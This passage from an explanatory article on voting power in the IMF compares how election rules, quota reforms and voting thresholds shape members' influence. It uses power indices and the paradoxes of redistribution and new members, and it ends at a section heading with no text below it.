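For the other 23 directors, influence per percentage point of vote share rose by a little over 1 percent with the reform, from about 0.0320 to 0.0324. This explains the consistent gap between changes in share and changes in influence. Japan lost 1.4 percent of its vote share, but each remaining point carried about that much more influence, so its total influence hardly changed. China gained from both a larger share and more influence per point. The rise in influence per point probably comes from the small cut in the United States' share, since a smaller US block leaves the leading candidates nearly tied slightly more often.

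### The choice of rule can matter more than the reform

The next table shows each director's influence after the reform under all three rules. The last column shows how much that influence changes if the Board uses a runoff instead of plurality.

| Director | Plurality | Copeland | Runoff | Runoff compared with plurality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7030 | 0.6790 | 0.6653 | −5.4 |
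| Japan | 0.1989 | 0.2159 | 0.2233 | +12.3 |
| China | 0.1967 | 0.2135 | 0.2209 | +12.3 |
| Netherlands' group | 0.1755 | 0.1910 | 0.1983 | +13.0 |
| Germany | 0.1720 | 0.1876 | 0.1950 | +13.4 |
| Italy's group | 0.1337 | 0.1465 | 0.1533 | +14.7 |
| Brazil's group | 0.0993 | 0.1096 | 0.1154 | +16.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.0652 | 0.0723 | 0.0767 | +17.6 |
| Argentina's group | 0.0515 | 0.0573 | 0.0610 | +18.4 |

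The United States has the most influence under plurality and the least with a runoff, while the reverse is true for all 23 other directors. The smallest directors gain the most from a runoff in relative terms.

Plurality favours the largest member because the other members can split their votes, as in the 6-5-3 committee. If the United States supports a and the others divide between b and c, a can win even if directors with most of the votes rank a last. A runoff lets the supporters of b and c combine against a. It also gives directors whose favourite came third a say in the choice between the other two, which they lack under plurality.

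For 20 of the 24 directors, the largest difference between voting rules is greater than the effect of the reform. The exceptions are China, Saudi Arabia, the Netherlands' group and Brazil's group. Brazil's group is a close case. Under plurality, the reform raised its influence by 0.0158, slightly less than the 0.0161 that a switch to a runoff would add. But under a runoff, the reform added 0.0175, more than the largest difference between rules under either set of votes.

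Switching from plurality to a runoff would reduce the United States' influence by about four times as much as the reform did. The switch would increase the influence of Italy's group by 0.0196, while the reform reduced it by 0.0012. The IMF could make the switch by defining what "a majority of the votes cast" means, without amending a treaty or changing any quotas.

In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz and colleagues compared the winners directly. The reform changes the winner in about 5 percent of all possible preference profiles, or about one election in 20 under impartial culture. Switching between plurality and Copeland changes it in almost 15 percent. By this measure, too, the voting rule matters more than the reform.

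The rules also differ in how closely influence follows votes. For the 6-5-3 committee, the distance between vote shares and normalised influence was smaller under plurality than under Copeland or a runoff. But for the Executive Board after the reform, the distance is about 8.3 percent under plurality, 4.3 percent under Copeland and 2.5 percent under a runoff. The main reason is the United States, whose share of total influence is 20.6 percent under plurality, 18.6 percent under Copeland and 17.6 percent under a runoff. Of these three rules, someone who wants influence to match the agreed vote shares should therefore prefer a runoff.

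Quotas still matter, because vote shares affect loans, budgets and every other decision, whereas the three rules differ only if there are at least three candidates. But the comparison shows that, for most directors, the changes in vote shares that governments negotiated for years had a smaller effect on this election than the choice of rule, which the IMF has left open.

### How often directors get the candidate they want

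Mayer and Napel used the votes after the reform to study success rather than influence. They measured success by the probability that a director's favourite wins, and by a score of 1 if the favourite wins, 1/2 if the second choice wins and 0 if the last choice wins. A director with no votes would see its favourite win a third of the time and have an average score of 1/2, because its ranking would be unrelated to the result.

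The two measures together also reveal how often a director's second and last choices win. If $p_1$ is the probability of the first choice and $S$ is the average score, then the probability of the second choice is $2(S-p_1)$. For the United States and China, this gives:

| Director and rule | First choice wins (%) | Second choice wins (%) | Last choice wins (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
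| United States, plurality | 76.4 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0.8226 |
| United States, runoff | 72.0 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 0.7985 |
| United States, Copeland | 71.1 | 20.0 | 8.9 | 0.8108 |
| China, plurality | 43.8 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 0.5786 |
| China, runoff | 43.6 | 30.9 | 25.5 | 0.5905 |
| China, Copeland | 42.8 | 32.2 | 25.0 | 0.5892 |

Under plurality, a director's second and last choices are equally likely to win, because the ballot names only a favourite. The other two rules also use the rest of the ranking, which helps directors avoid their last choice.

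Each director is most likely to get its favourite under plurality. By the average score, however, plurality is best only for the United States, and a runoff is best for all the others. Under a runoff, China, for example, is very slightly less likely to get its favourite but noticeably less likely to get its last choice.

Mayer and Napel conclude that plurality makes the worst result more likely for every director except the United States. But the United States' last choice also wins more often under plurality (11.8 percent of the time) than under Copeland (8.9 percent). If the United States mainly wanted to keep out one unacceptable candidate, Copeland would suit it best.

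The United States' score differs by 0.024 between plurality and a runoff. This is about as large as the gap under plurality between the scores of Indonesia's group, which has 4.33 percent of the votes, and Iran's, which has 2.54 percent. Only China's vote share changed enough to affect its success by clearly more than this.

Success is also more unequal than votes. Under plurality, the United States' favourite wins with probability 0.7635, compared with 0.3594 for the favourite of Argentina's group, which has the fewest votes. Even a member without votes would see its favourite win with probability one third. The United States exceeds that baseline by 0.430 and Argentina's group by 0.026, a ratio of about 16.5, although the United States has less than 10.5 times as many votes.

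The apparent inequality depends on the voting rule and the measure. The ratio of average scores is also about 16.5 under plurality, but about 12.5 with a runoff. Under plurality, the United States has 13.7 times as much influence as Argentina's group.

For most directors, having votes only slightly raises the chance that their favourite wins. Japan has the second-largest share of votes, but its favourite wins only 44 percent of the time under plurality, compared with 33 percent for a member without votes. The United States is the only director whose favourite wins more than half the time.

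The success results also help to explain the United States' influence under plurality. Alternative *a* wins 76.4 percent of the time if the United States supports it, but only 11.8 percent of the time if the United States supports *b* instead. The switch therefore turns a win for *a* into a loss in about 64.5 percent of cases. The influence index is higher, at 70.3 percent, because in roughly another 6 percent of cases *a* would have lost either way and the switch changes the winner from *c* to *b*.

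### A larger Board

The Executive Board has since gained a 25th director, intended for sub-Saharan Africa. The Board of Governors decided to add the seat in July 2024, and the election of directors that October completed the change, Business Today NG reported. Dividing the region's countries among three directors instead of two also changes which countries' votes count as a single block.

This probably makes little difference to the main results. If three directors equally shared the 4.71 percent of votes that South Africa's and the Congo's groups had in the simulation, the standard deviation of the gap between two candidates would fall by only about 0.1 point. The United States would still have more than enough votes to close a typical gap. Ethiopia's group, with 1.40 percent of the votes, would have an influence of about 0.045 under plurality if each percentage point were still worth 0.0324.

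That figure would apply to the director, not to Ethiopia. The simulation gives no influence values for the 182 countries that share a director, because each country's influence depends on how its group reaches a decision.

### Does the formal vote matter?

More seriously, the Board may never hold such a vote. The announcements of 2011, 2016 and 2024 all give consensus as the objective, and the Bretton Woods Project (2020) reports that the Executive Board generally keeps voting to a minimum.

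Recent selections each had one candidate rather than three. The IMF (2019) announced that Kristalina Georgieva, then chief executive of the World Bank, was the only nominee. Two days before nominations closed, the Board of Governors had completed a vote to remove an age limit that would have barred her. The IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Managing Director (MD) Selection* (2024) records that she was again the only candidate when the Executive Board gave her a second term in April 2024.

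Mayer and Napel reply that negotiations take place in "the shadow" of the official voting rules. Directors who know they would lose a vote have less reason to hold out, so the candidate everyone agrees on may be the one who would have won. In their preferred interpretation, the Board holds informal straw votes and then presents the winner as the consensus choice. Kurz and colleagues also assume that consensus usually emerges this way.

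This seems plausible for vote shares, because every director knows them. It is less convincing for the differences between plurality, Copeland and a runoff. If nobody knows which rule would apply, directors cannot work out who would win a formal vote among three candidates, and they may also bargain over the rule. The results for the three rules show what governments would gain or lose from settling on one of them, not how much influence they had in 2019 or 2024.

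If there is only one nominee, the important bargaining must have taken place earlier, and the governments involved did not choose independently. Every Managing Director so far has been European. Mayer and Napel describe an informal process in which European governments and the United States agreed on the candidate in advance.

The vote shares may explain why such an agreement can hold. Eight directors represent Germany, France, the United Kingdom, or groups whose largest member is the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Sweden or Switzerland. Together with the United States, they had 53.1 percent of the votes before the reform and 50.8 percent after it. Some of these groups also include countries outside Europe, such as Mexico, so their directors might not all vote the same way. But if all eight directors and the United States agreed on a first choice, they could still elect a Managing Director under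 any of the three rules.

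## How a member can lose votes and gain influence

In a yes-or-no vote, a member can lose votes and still become decisive more often. Suppose A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the votes, and a proposal needs 51 percent. A reform then changes the shares to 48, 37 and 15 percent, so C loses a quarter of its votes. For each way A and B can vote, the table gives the percentage in favour without C and with C:

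| A and B | Before the reform | C decisive? | After the reform | C decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both no | 0, 20 | no | 0, 15 | no |
| A yes, B no | 50, 70 | yes | 48, 63 | yes |
| A no, B yes | 30, 50 | no | 37, 52 | yes |
| both yes | 80, 100 | no | 85, 100 | no |

C's Penrose-Banzhaf index rises from 1/4 to 1/2, its normalised index from 1/5 to 1/3, and its Shapley-Shubik index from 1/6 to 1/3, so C gains influence on all three indices.

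C gained influence because the reform ended A's veto, as the third row shows. Before the reform, B and C together had 50 percent of the votes and could pass nothing without A. The reform took 2 points from A and gave B 7, which left B and C with 52 percent, enough to pass a proposal on their own. C's own loss of five points did not help it. If C had given those points to B and nothing else had changed, the shares would have been 50, 35 and 15 percent, and C's index would have stayed at 1/4. If C had given them to A, A would have had a majority and C would have had no influence.

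A member that gives votes to one other member cannot become decisive more often if the threshold and all other members' votes stay the same. If the recipient votes no, the donor has fewer votes to add to an unchanged total in favour. If the recipient votes yes, the two together still have the same number of votes, but more of them are in favour before the donor's votes are counted, so the proposal may pass without the donor. In both cases, the donor may stop being decisive in some voting patterns but cannot become decisive in new ones. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, report that this holds whatever the probability of each voting pattern, so it also applies to the Shapley-Shubik index.

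Felsenthal and Machover therefore see nothing paradoxical in a case like C's, where several members' votes change at once. They call an index paradoxical only if a member's score can rise when that member gives votes to another and nothing else changes. This can happen with the normalised index, as it did in their committee with 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes.

### When the paradox is possible

The usual name for a case like C's is the *paradox of redistribution*. Fischer and Schotter (1978), in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*, proved that no division of votes rules it out once a committee is large enough. Whatever the present shares, there is a new set of shares that gives some member fewer votes and a higher index. The size required depends on the index and the threshold:

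| Index | Any threshold from one half up to, but not including, unanimity | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised Penrose-Banzhaf | 6 or more members | 4 or more members |
| Shapley-Shubik | 7 or more members | 4 or more members |

Normalised values add up to one, so the weakest of six members has at most 1/6. The proof therefore only needs new shares that give this member 1/5, however few votes it has. One of Fischer and Schotter's examples has eight members and a threshold of 70 percent. Under the new shares, the member that was weakest has 1 percent, two others have 69.25 and 29.25 percent, and the remaining five have 0.1 percent each.

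The largest member needs another 0.75 points to win. It can get them from the weakest member or from the one with 29.25 percent, but not from the other five, who have only half a point together. Those five therefore never change the outcome, and the other three are in the same position as A, B and C before the reform, with normalised values of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The same construction works even if the weakest member has only a hundredth of a percent, so its share can always be made smaller than it was before.

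In the same arrangement, the weakest member's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/6, so that member's starting value is certain to be lower only if the committee has at least seven members. Under a simple majority, two members can each hold almost half the votes. Any two of the three members with influence can then pass a proposal, so the weakest of the three has 1/3 by either index, and a committee of four is large enough to guarantee that this member started with less.

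In some smaller committees, no redistribution of votes can give any member fewer votes and more influence. One example is a three-member committee with a threshold of 70 percent and vote shares of 55, 23 and 22 percent.

Fischer and Schotter's proof needs values that add up to one, which unnormalised Penrose-Banzhaf values do not. But a similar theorem holds for them. Under impartial culture, a member's success rate is $1/2 + \psi_i/2$, so $\psi_i$ is the probability that the member gets its way minus the probability that it does not. Adding this up over all members gives the average number of members who get their way minus the average number who do not. That difference can be no larger than the average gap between the bigger and the smaller camp:

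$$\sum_i \psi_i \le E\,\big|\text{yes voters} - \text{no voters}\big|.$$

When ten members toss fair coins, the gap between heads and tails averages 2.46, so the weakest member's index is at most a tenth of that, or 0.246. Fischer and Schotter's arrangement gives that member a higher index, 1/4. With ten or more members, a redistribution can therefore always take votes from some member and make it decisive more often, so the paradox is not just a product of normalising. Under a simple majority, four members are again enough.

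Because the theorem shows only that the paradox is possible, Fischer and Schotter estimated how often it occurs by comparing randomly drawn pairs of vote distributions. With three members and a simple majority, 617 of 10,000 pairs contained a paradox, close to the exact probability of 1/16. With six members, the frequency was about 30 percent. It was lowest at thresholds around 70 percent, and they had no simple explanation for this.

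These frequencies are weak evidence about ordinary reforms, because the second distribution was unrelated to the first. Governments that renegotiate quotas start from the existing shares and usually change them by a percentage point or less.

### New members

A member's share of the votes also falls when others join. Luxembourg had 1 of the 17 votes in the EEC Council until 1972 and could never change a qualified-majority decision on a Commission proposal. In 1973, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined. The four largest countries then had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5, Denmark and Ireland 3, and Luxembourg 2. A proposal needed 41 of the 58 votes.

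Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent, but it was now decisive whenever the other eight members cast 39 or 40 votes in favour. Their votes cannot add up to 39. They add up to 40 if only the four large countries vote in favour, or if only three of them and Belgium and the Netherlands do, which can happen in four ways. Luxembourg was therefore decisive in 5 of the 256 possible combinations of the other members' votes, and its Penrose-Banzhaf index rose from zero to about 0.02.

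The threshold hardly changed as a share of the votes, rising from 70.6 to 70.7 percent. Luxembourg gained influence because of how the members' votes happened to add up, which was also why it had lacked influence before.

Steven Brams and Paul Affuso described this case in 1976 and called it the *paradox of new members*. Fischer and Schotter treat it as a special case of redistribution in which the newcomers start with no votes. They also report Joseph Raanan's proof that the paradox arises under every index that meets four reasonable conditions, so a better index would not remove it. Experimenters have since recreated such enlargements in the laboratory.

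A new member can increase an existing member's influence by giving it another possible partner. If two members have 60 and 40 percent of the votes and a proposal needs 70 percent to pass, each needs the other's support and has an index of 1/2. If a third member joins and the shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent, the first member can pass a proposal with either of the others. Its share has fallen by ten percentage points, but its index has risen to 3/4.

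### The IMF's quota changes of 1978

The Second Amendment to the IMF's Articles of Agreement came into force on 1 April 1978, together with changes in quotas. Dreyer and Schotter (1980), in *Power Relationships in the International Monetary Fund*, calculated each member's normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index under the old and the new votes. For 38 countries, the share of the votes fell but the index rose. Dreyer and Schotter concluded that the negotiators might in many cases have achieved the opposite of what they intended.

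However, the two sets of calculations also used different thresholds. The most important decisions first required 80 percent of the votes and later 85. *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF* (Leech and Leech) reports that the Fund raised the threshold when the United States decided to reduce its quota. A member with less than 20 percent of the votes cannot block an 80 percent decision alone, so the higher threshold preserved the US veto.

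A higher threshold brings members' normalised values closer together, which favours small members even if nobody's votes change. In the 6-5-3 committee, raising the threshold from 9 to 12 votes increases the normalised index of each smaller member from 1/5 to 1/3, although neither becomes decisive more often.

Fischer and Schotter reply that the paradox can also occur with a constant threshold, and their examples confirm this. But the examples do not show how many of the 38 countries would have gained influence without the change from 80 to 85 percent. Finding out would require comparing the old and new votes at the same threshold. The count of 38 combines the effect of the new quotas with that of the new threshold, and the threshold could easily have had the larger effect on a country whose share fell only slightly.

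### The quota reforms between 2006 and 2012

Later reforms allow a cleaner comparison. Leech and Leech's study, which appeared in a collection edited by Holler and Nurmi (2013), *Power, Voting, and Voting Power*, uses a simple majority throughout. A first round of reform gave extra quotas to China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, whose shares had fallen far behind their economies. A second round introduced a simpler quota formula, tripled basic votes and gave the same four countries further increases. The table gives vote shares and normalised Penrose-Banzhaf indices in the Board of Governors, in percent:

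| Member | Share 2006 | Share 2008 | Share 2012 | Index 2006 | Index 2008 | Index 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.09 | 16.77 | 16.75 | 24.49 | 23.80 | 24.29 |
| Japan | 6.13 | 6.02 | 6.23 | 5.46 | 5.41 | 5.50 |
| France | 4.95 | 4.86 | 4.29 | 4.48 | 4.42 | 3.89 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.22 | 3.16 | 2.80 | 2.94 | 2.90 | 2.56 |
| China | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.81 | 2.69 | 3.35 | 3.46 |
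| India | 1.92 | 1.89 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 1.74 | 2.14 |
| Mexico | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| South Korea | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

China gained the most, followed by South Korea and India, while France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia were among those that lost. For every member except the United States and Japan, the change in the index is roughly nine tenths of the change in share. The United States has about 24 percent of the total influence, so the other members have 76 percent of the influence with 83 percent of the votes.

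Leech and Leech called the effects of the reforms disappointingly small. No member's share changed by a full percentage point. The Gini coefficient of the index, which is 0 if all members are equal and approaches 1 if one member has everything, fell only from 0.796 to 0.777.

Between 2008 and 2012, the United States lost 0.02 points of vote share but gained 0.49 points on the index. This is a small paradox of redistribution, and normalisation alone does not seem to explain it. The big European shares shrank, so the other members' votes were spread more evenly and tended to split closer to the middle. Calculated from the published shares, the standard deviation of the others' yes votes fell from about 7.2 to 7.0 percentage points. Under the normal approximation, this raises the probability that the United States is decisive from about 75.5 to 77 percent. The reform was meant to help emerging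 economies, but it slightly strengthened the largest member because much of what those economies gained came from mid-sized members.

Leech and Leech also estimated the influence countries have through the groups that share an executive director, by multiplying a country's index within its group by the director's index on the Executive Board. Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland had considerably more influence by this measure than their votes would suggest. A country with more than half of its group's votes would decide how the director casts all of them, so a country could gain influence by joining a group in which it would have that majority, without any change in quotas. The calculation assumes that groups settle disagreements by formal majority vote, which they need not do.

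### The snapshot of February 2016

The most striking IMF case lasted only a few weeks. After the 14th review took effect, a member's new votes counted only once it had paid for its quota increase. Kurz used the votes as of 17 February 2016, when the United States and Japan had paid but China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom had not. The US share had risen from 16.7 to 23.3 percent and Japan's from 6.2 to 8.7 percent. By April, when more members had paid, the US share was back at 16.73 percent, according to CEPR's *US and Europe Continue to Maintain Control of IMF* (2016).

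Between July 2015 and February 2016, China's votes rose from 95,997 to 96,305, because basic votes are a fixed percentage of the total and rose by 308 for every member. Its share of all votes fell from 3.81 to 2.70 percent over the same period, although the reform would eventually raise it to about 6 percent.

Kurz calculated exact indices for both dates. With a threshold of 85 percent, they are, in percent:

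| | China 2015 | China 2016 | Germany 2015 | Germany 2016 | France 2015 | France 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 3.81 | 2.70 | 5.81 | 4.11 | 4.29 | 3.03 |
| Normalised Penrose-Banzhaf | 2.83 | 2.97 | 2.85 | 3.17 | 2.84 | 3.06 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 3.80 | 2.79 | 6.02 | 4.36 | 4.31 | 3.16 |

All three countries lost almost 30 percent of their vote share but gained in the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index. So did the United Kingdom, which has the same number of votes as France. Among members that had paid, Jamaica, Serbia and Uruguay also lost a little vote share but rose slightly in the index. Most members that had not paid lost by both measures. Italy's index, for example, fell from 2.78 to 2.77 percent and Belgium's from 2.35 to 1.98 percent.

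The Shapley-Shubik values of China, Germany and France fell by more than a quarter, roughly in line with their votes. With a threshold of 50 percent, the paradox also disappears for these countries under the Penrose-Banzhaf index. At that threshold, China's normalised value fell from 3.46 to 1.98 percent, while that of the United States rose from 24.3 to 45.4 percent.

### Was China's gain real?

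The unnormalised index rose too, so the rise in the normalised index does not merely reflect larger losses by other members. Kurz's exact counts show that China was decisive in $9.14 \times 10^{50}$ patterns of the other members' votes in July 2015 and in $4.18 \times 10^{51}$ in February 2016. Dividing these counts by $2^{187}$ gives China's Penrose-Banzhaf index, which increased 4.6-fold, from about 4.7 to 21.3 in a million. The published percentages imply a 4.9-fold increase for Germany and a 4.7-fold increase for France.

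Every member's index more than tripled, even if its normalised value fell. Belgium's, for instance, rose 3.7-fold. The Board as a whole had become more likely to pass a proposal. If members vote by tossing fair coins, the probability of passing rose from about 1 in 426,000 to 1 in 87,000. The votes in favour usually come to about half the total, and reaching the required 85 percent is extremely rare. It happened more often once more votes were concentrated in the United States and Japan, because the total in favour then varied more.

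Coleman's measures separate this effect from China's own position. The United States has a veto, so it is decisive in every voting pattern that passes a proposal. Dividing China's index by the US index therefore gives China's power to prevent action, the chance that it could have stopped a proposal that passed. This fell from 99.2 to 92.8 percent. China's power to initiate action, the chance that it could have made a failed proposal pass, rose 4.6-fold but was still only about 11 in a million.

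The same figures explain the normalised index. Its value for a member with a veto is one divided by the average number of decisive members when a proposal passes. That number fell from about 35 to 31. China was decisive in a smaller fraction of passing votes, but it shared that position with fewer others:

$$\frac{0.992}{35.1} = 2.83\%, \qquad \frac{0.928}{31.3} = 2.97\%.$$

The numerator of China's normalised index fell by 6 percent and the denominator by 11 percent, so the index rose even though China's ability to block decisions had weakened.

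These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. China gained influence if influence means the probability of being decisive when every member votes independently, but lost influence if it means the ability to block what the others want. The second measure seems more relevant to decisions that need 85 percent of the votes, because the Fund passes such decisions far more often than it would if members voted by coin toss. The Shapley-Shubik index, which treats broad agreement as much more likely, also shows a loss.

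As with C, China gained influence because other members' votes changed. Its smaller share was not an advantage in itself, even by the unnormalised Penrose-Banzhaf index, because moving votes to China from any one other member would have left it decisive at least as often.

In other cases, normalising alone produces the paradox. Fischer and Schotter give an example with four members, a threshold of 60 percent, and shares that change from 37.8, 20.2, 25.4 and 16.6 percent to 27.9, 18.7, 7.1 and 46.4 percent. The second member's normalised index rises from 1/6 to 1/5, but the member is still decisive in two of the eight patterns of the others' votes, and its Shapley-Shubik index stays at 1/6. The normalised index rises only because the number of decisive patterns, summed over all members, has fallen.

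Some theorists have rejected indices for producing such results. Laruelle and Valenciano doubt that these results are good grounds for rejection, because many of the supposed paradoxes have a simple explanation once it is clear what the index measures and how members vote. Holler and Napel (2004) argue further that if more votes can leave a member with less power under plausible assumptions about behaviour, a good measure should be able to show it. An index that always followed vote shares would have credited Luxembourg with influence it did not have before 1973, and would have failed to show the influence it gained afterwards.

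## How the required majority changes influence in the IMF's Board of Governors

A country's influence in the Board of Governors can change while everyone's votes stay the same, because it also depends on the threshold. Petróczy kept the votes fixed and calculated the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index of all 191 members at each threshold from 50 to 87 percent. The table compares vote shares with the results at the two thresholds that the Board uses, in percent:

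| Member | Index at 50 percent | Vote share | Index at 85 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26 | 16.49 | 2.90 |
| Japan | 5.54 | 6.14 | 2.90 |
| China | 5.49 | 6.08 | 2.90 |
| Germany | 4.84 | 5.31 | 2.90 |
| France | 3.70 | 4.03 | 2.89 |
| Italy | 2.78 | 3.02 | 2.81 |
| India | 2.43 | 2.63 | 2.73 |
| Brazil | 2.05 | 2.22 | 2.58 |
| South Korea | 1.60 | 1.73 | 2.28 |
| Norway | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
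| Ethiopia | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

With a required majority of 50 percent, the United States' share of influence is 41 percent larger than its share of votes, while every other member's share of influence is slightly smaller than its share of votes. At 85 percent, the seven largest members each have a smaller share of influence than of votes, while India and all members with fewer votes than India have a larger one. Ethiopia's share of influence is then about 1.7 times its share of votes. The gaps between the two shares, added up over all members, total about 13.5 percentage points with a 50 percent majority and about 50 points with an 85 percent majority.

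Petróczy describes the quota increase of the 16th review as already in effect, although the IMF was still extending the period for members to consent to it in May 2026. The slip does not affect her results, because she used the votes of the 14th review and the shares would be the same under the 16th.

### Why US influence falls and medium-sized members have two peaks

If the other 190 members vote by tossing fair coins, their yes votes average 41.8 percent of the total, half of the 83.51 percent they hold, with a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. The United States is decisive when these yes votes fall short of the threshold by no more than 16.49 points, its own share of the vote. With a threshold of 50 percent, the others' yes votes must be between 33.5 and 50 percent. This range is centered on the average, and they fall within it about 75 percent of the time. Raising the threshold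 moves the range away from the average. At a threshold of 58 percent, the United States is decisive about half of the time, and at 70 percent, only about 5 percent of the time.

Other members also become decisive less often at high thresholds, but as the threshold rises, they at first lose less influence than the United States does, and some gain. Yes votes tend to total about 58 percent if the United States votes yes and 42 percent if it votes no. At a threshold of 50 percent, the US vote therefore often decides the outcome by a comfortable margin. At 58 percent, a US yes vote typically brings the total close to the threshold, where Japan's 6 percent can decide the outcome.

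Using the votes of 1999, Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, found that Japan's probability of being decisive was 16.7 percent at a threshold of 50 percent, about 18 percent at 55 and 60, and only 5 percent at 70. Japan's normalised index peaked at a higher threshold, 65 percent, because the US index was still falling quickly.

Beyond that point, Japan's share of the influence falls as those of smaller members rise. Coalitions that reach a very high threshold usually have few votes to spare, so a country with 2 percent of the votes can block them almost as often as one with 6 percent. The smaller the country, the higher the threshold at which its index peaks. In Petróczy's results, the peaks for Norway and Luxembourg are farther from the middle than those for the large members, and Iceland's is close to unanimity, where all members have the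 same index.

The second peak lies below 50 percent and mirrors the first. If everyone reverses their vote, a voting pattern that makes a member decisive at a threshold of 65 percent becomes one that makes it decisive at 35 percent. A curve that peaks at 65 percent therefore also peaks at 35 percent, forming an M. The US curve has only one peak, in the middle.

Kurz plotted the index of each of the five largest members at 1,001 thresholds from 0 to 100 percent. The five indices are almost the same below 15 percent and above 85 percent, but they are very sensitive to the threshold between about 25 and 75 percent. The IMF uses no threshold below one half, so only the upper half of the range matters in practice.

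### Why the United States and Japan have the same index at 85 percent

The United States can by itself block a decision that requires 85 percent of the votes, but Japan cannot, because the other members have 93.86 percent. It is therefore puzzling that both countries have an index of 2.90 percent.

Japan, China and Germany are decisive in nearly all the voting patterns in which the United States is, because if members decide their votes by coin toss, a proposal that reaches 85 percent hardly ever gets much more. Suppose one passes with 87 percent of the votes, including Japan's. If Japan switches to no, support drops to just under 81 percent and the proposal fails. Japan's vote is unnecessary only if support starts above 91 percent, which almost never happens with random votes.

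Normalising then makes all four look weak, because each gets only about 1/34 of the total, where 34 is the average number of decisive members in a passing coalition. The size of the index is therefore a poor measure of the veto. Leech calculated a US index of 3.57 percent for the Board of Governors with an 85 percent majority in 1999, but 6.45 percent for the Executive Board, where the United States had the same veto but shared the total with only 23 other directors.

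Leech also calculated Coleman's measures, which separate the power to prevent a decision from the power to initiate one. In 1999, the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes and Japan 6.30 percent. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Threshold | Proposals that pass | Normalised index: US, Japan | Power to prevent: US, Japan | Power to initiate: US, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 25.4, 5.6 | 76.4, 16.7 | 76.4, 16.7 |
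| 60 | 21.9 | 15.9, 6.7 | 98.3, 41.1 | 27.6, 11.5 |
| 70 | 3.2 | 8.2, 6.5 | 99.99, 79.4 | 3.3, 2.6 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 4.8, 4.7 | 100, 98.5 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| 85 | 0.0012 | 3.6, 3.6 | 100, 99.8 | 0.0012, 0.0012 |

As the threshold rises from 50 to 85 percent, the US normalised index falls by six sevenths, but its power to block proposals rises from 76 to 100 percent. The US loses the ability to get proposals passed. At 85 percent, its support could change the outcome of only about one failed proposal in 80,000, and Japan's could change no more.

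Japan's figures show why Leech warns against comparing normalised values across thresholds. When the required majority increases from 50 to 70 percent, Japan's normalised index rises from 5.6 to 6.5 percent, although its probability of being decisive falls by more than two thirds.

Even on the power to prevent action, Japan and the United States score almost the same when the required majority is 85 percent. Yet the United States alone can block a quota change that the other 190 countries support, whereas a change opposed only by Japan passes easily. The Penrose-Banzhaf index gives these near-unanimous votes almost no weight because it treats each country's vote as a coin toss, which makes such broad agreement practically impossible. But they are much closer to how the Fund takes its most important decisions.

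The Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to broad agreement among members. With the 2015 votes and an 85 percent threshold, Kurz's values are 18.9 percent for the United States and 6.5 percent for Japan. The equal figures of 2.90 percent therefore depend on the assumption that members vote independently, and are not evidence that Japan has a veto of its own.

### The threshold at which influence matches votes

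US influence is well above the country's vote share when the required majority is 50 percent and far below it at 85 percent, so the two must match somewhere in between. Petróczy looked for the threshold that brings the influence of all 191 members closest to their vote shares. The sum of the gaps is smallest at 59 percent. If the gaps are squared first, so that large ones count more, the best threshold is 58 percent.

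Both measures give little weight to small countries, since a gap of 0.05 points is trivial for the United States but more than half of Ethiopia's vote share. Petróczy therefore also calculated the ratio of each member's index to its vote share and looked for the threshold that brings the worst ratio closest to one, which is again 58 percent. At that threshold, the United States has 16.93 percent of the influence with 16.49 percent of the votes, and no member's influence differs from its vote share by more than 2.7 percent of that share, the figure for Japan.

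An approximate formula for this threshold comes from work on the Council of the European Union. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, start from Owen's normal approximation for the total of many independent votes. If member $i$ has vote share $s_i$ and the threshold is $t$, its probability of being decisive is then about

$$\psi_i \approx \frac{s_i}{\sigma_i}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{t-\frac12}{\sigma_i}\right), \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac14\Big(\sum_j s_j^2 - s_i^2\Big),$$

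where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\sigma_i$ measures how widely the other members' yes votes vary.

For influence to be proportional to votes, everything after $s_i$ would have to be the same for all members. But $\sigma_i$ is smaller for a large member, because the votes left over when one takes it out vary less. A narrower normal curve is higher in the middle and lower in the tails. At 50 percent, large members therefore get more than their proportional share of influence, and at very high thresholds they get less. The two effects cancel one standard deviation above the middle, where slightly narrowing the curve does not change its height. This gives

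$$t^* \approx \frac12\left(1+\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\right).$$

Ruff (2009), in *Optimal Quota in a Mixed Fairness Model*, derived the same formula by comparing members two at a time. She looked for the threshold at which both members of a pair have the same ratio of index to vote share, and found that it hardly depends on the pair.

The squared vote shares of the IMF's members add up to about 0.048, so the formula gives a threshold of 60.9 percent. Petróczy reports the same value, but the formula in her paper omits the square. That version would always give 100 percent, since the shares add up to one.

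The formula is two or three points too high for the IMF because it relies on the largest voting share being much smaller than the square root in the formula. In an EU Council of 27 countries with votes proportional to the square root of their populations, the largest share is about 9 percent and the square root in the formula is about 23 percent. The formula then gives 61.6 percent, almost exactly the true optimum of 61.5 percent. In the IMF, the United States has 16.5 percent of the votes and the square root is 21.8 percent, so its share is much too large for the approximation to be reliable.

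### What a threshold of 58 percent would cost

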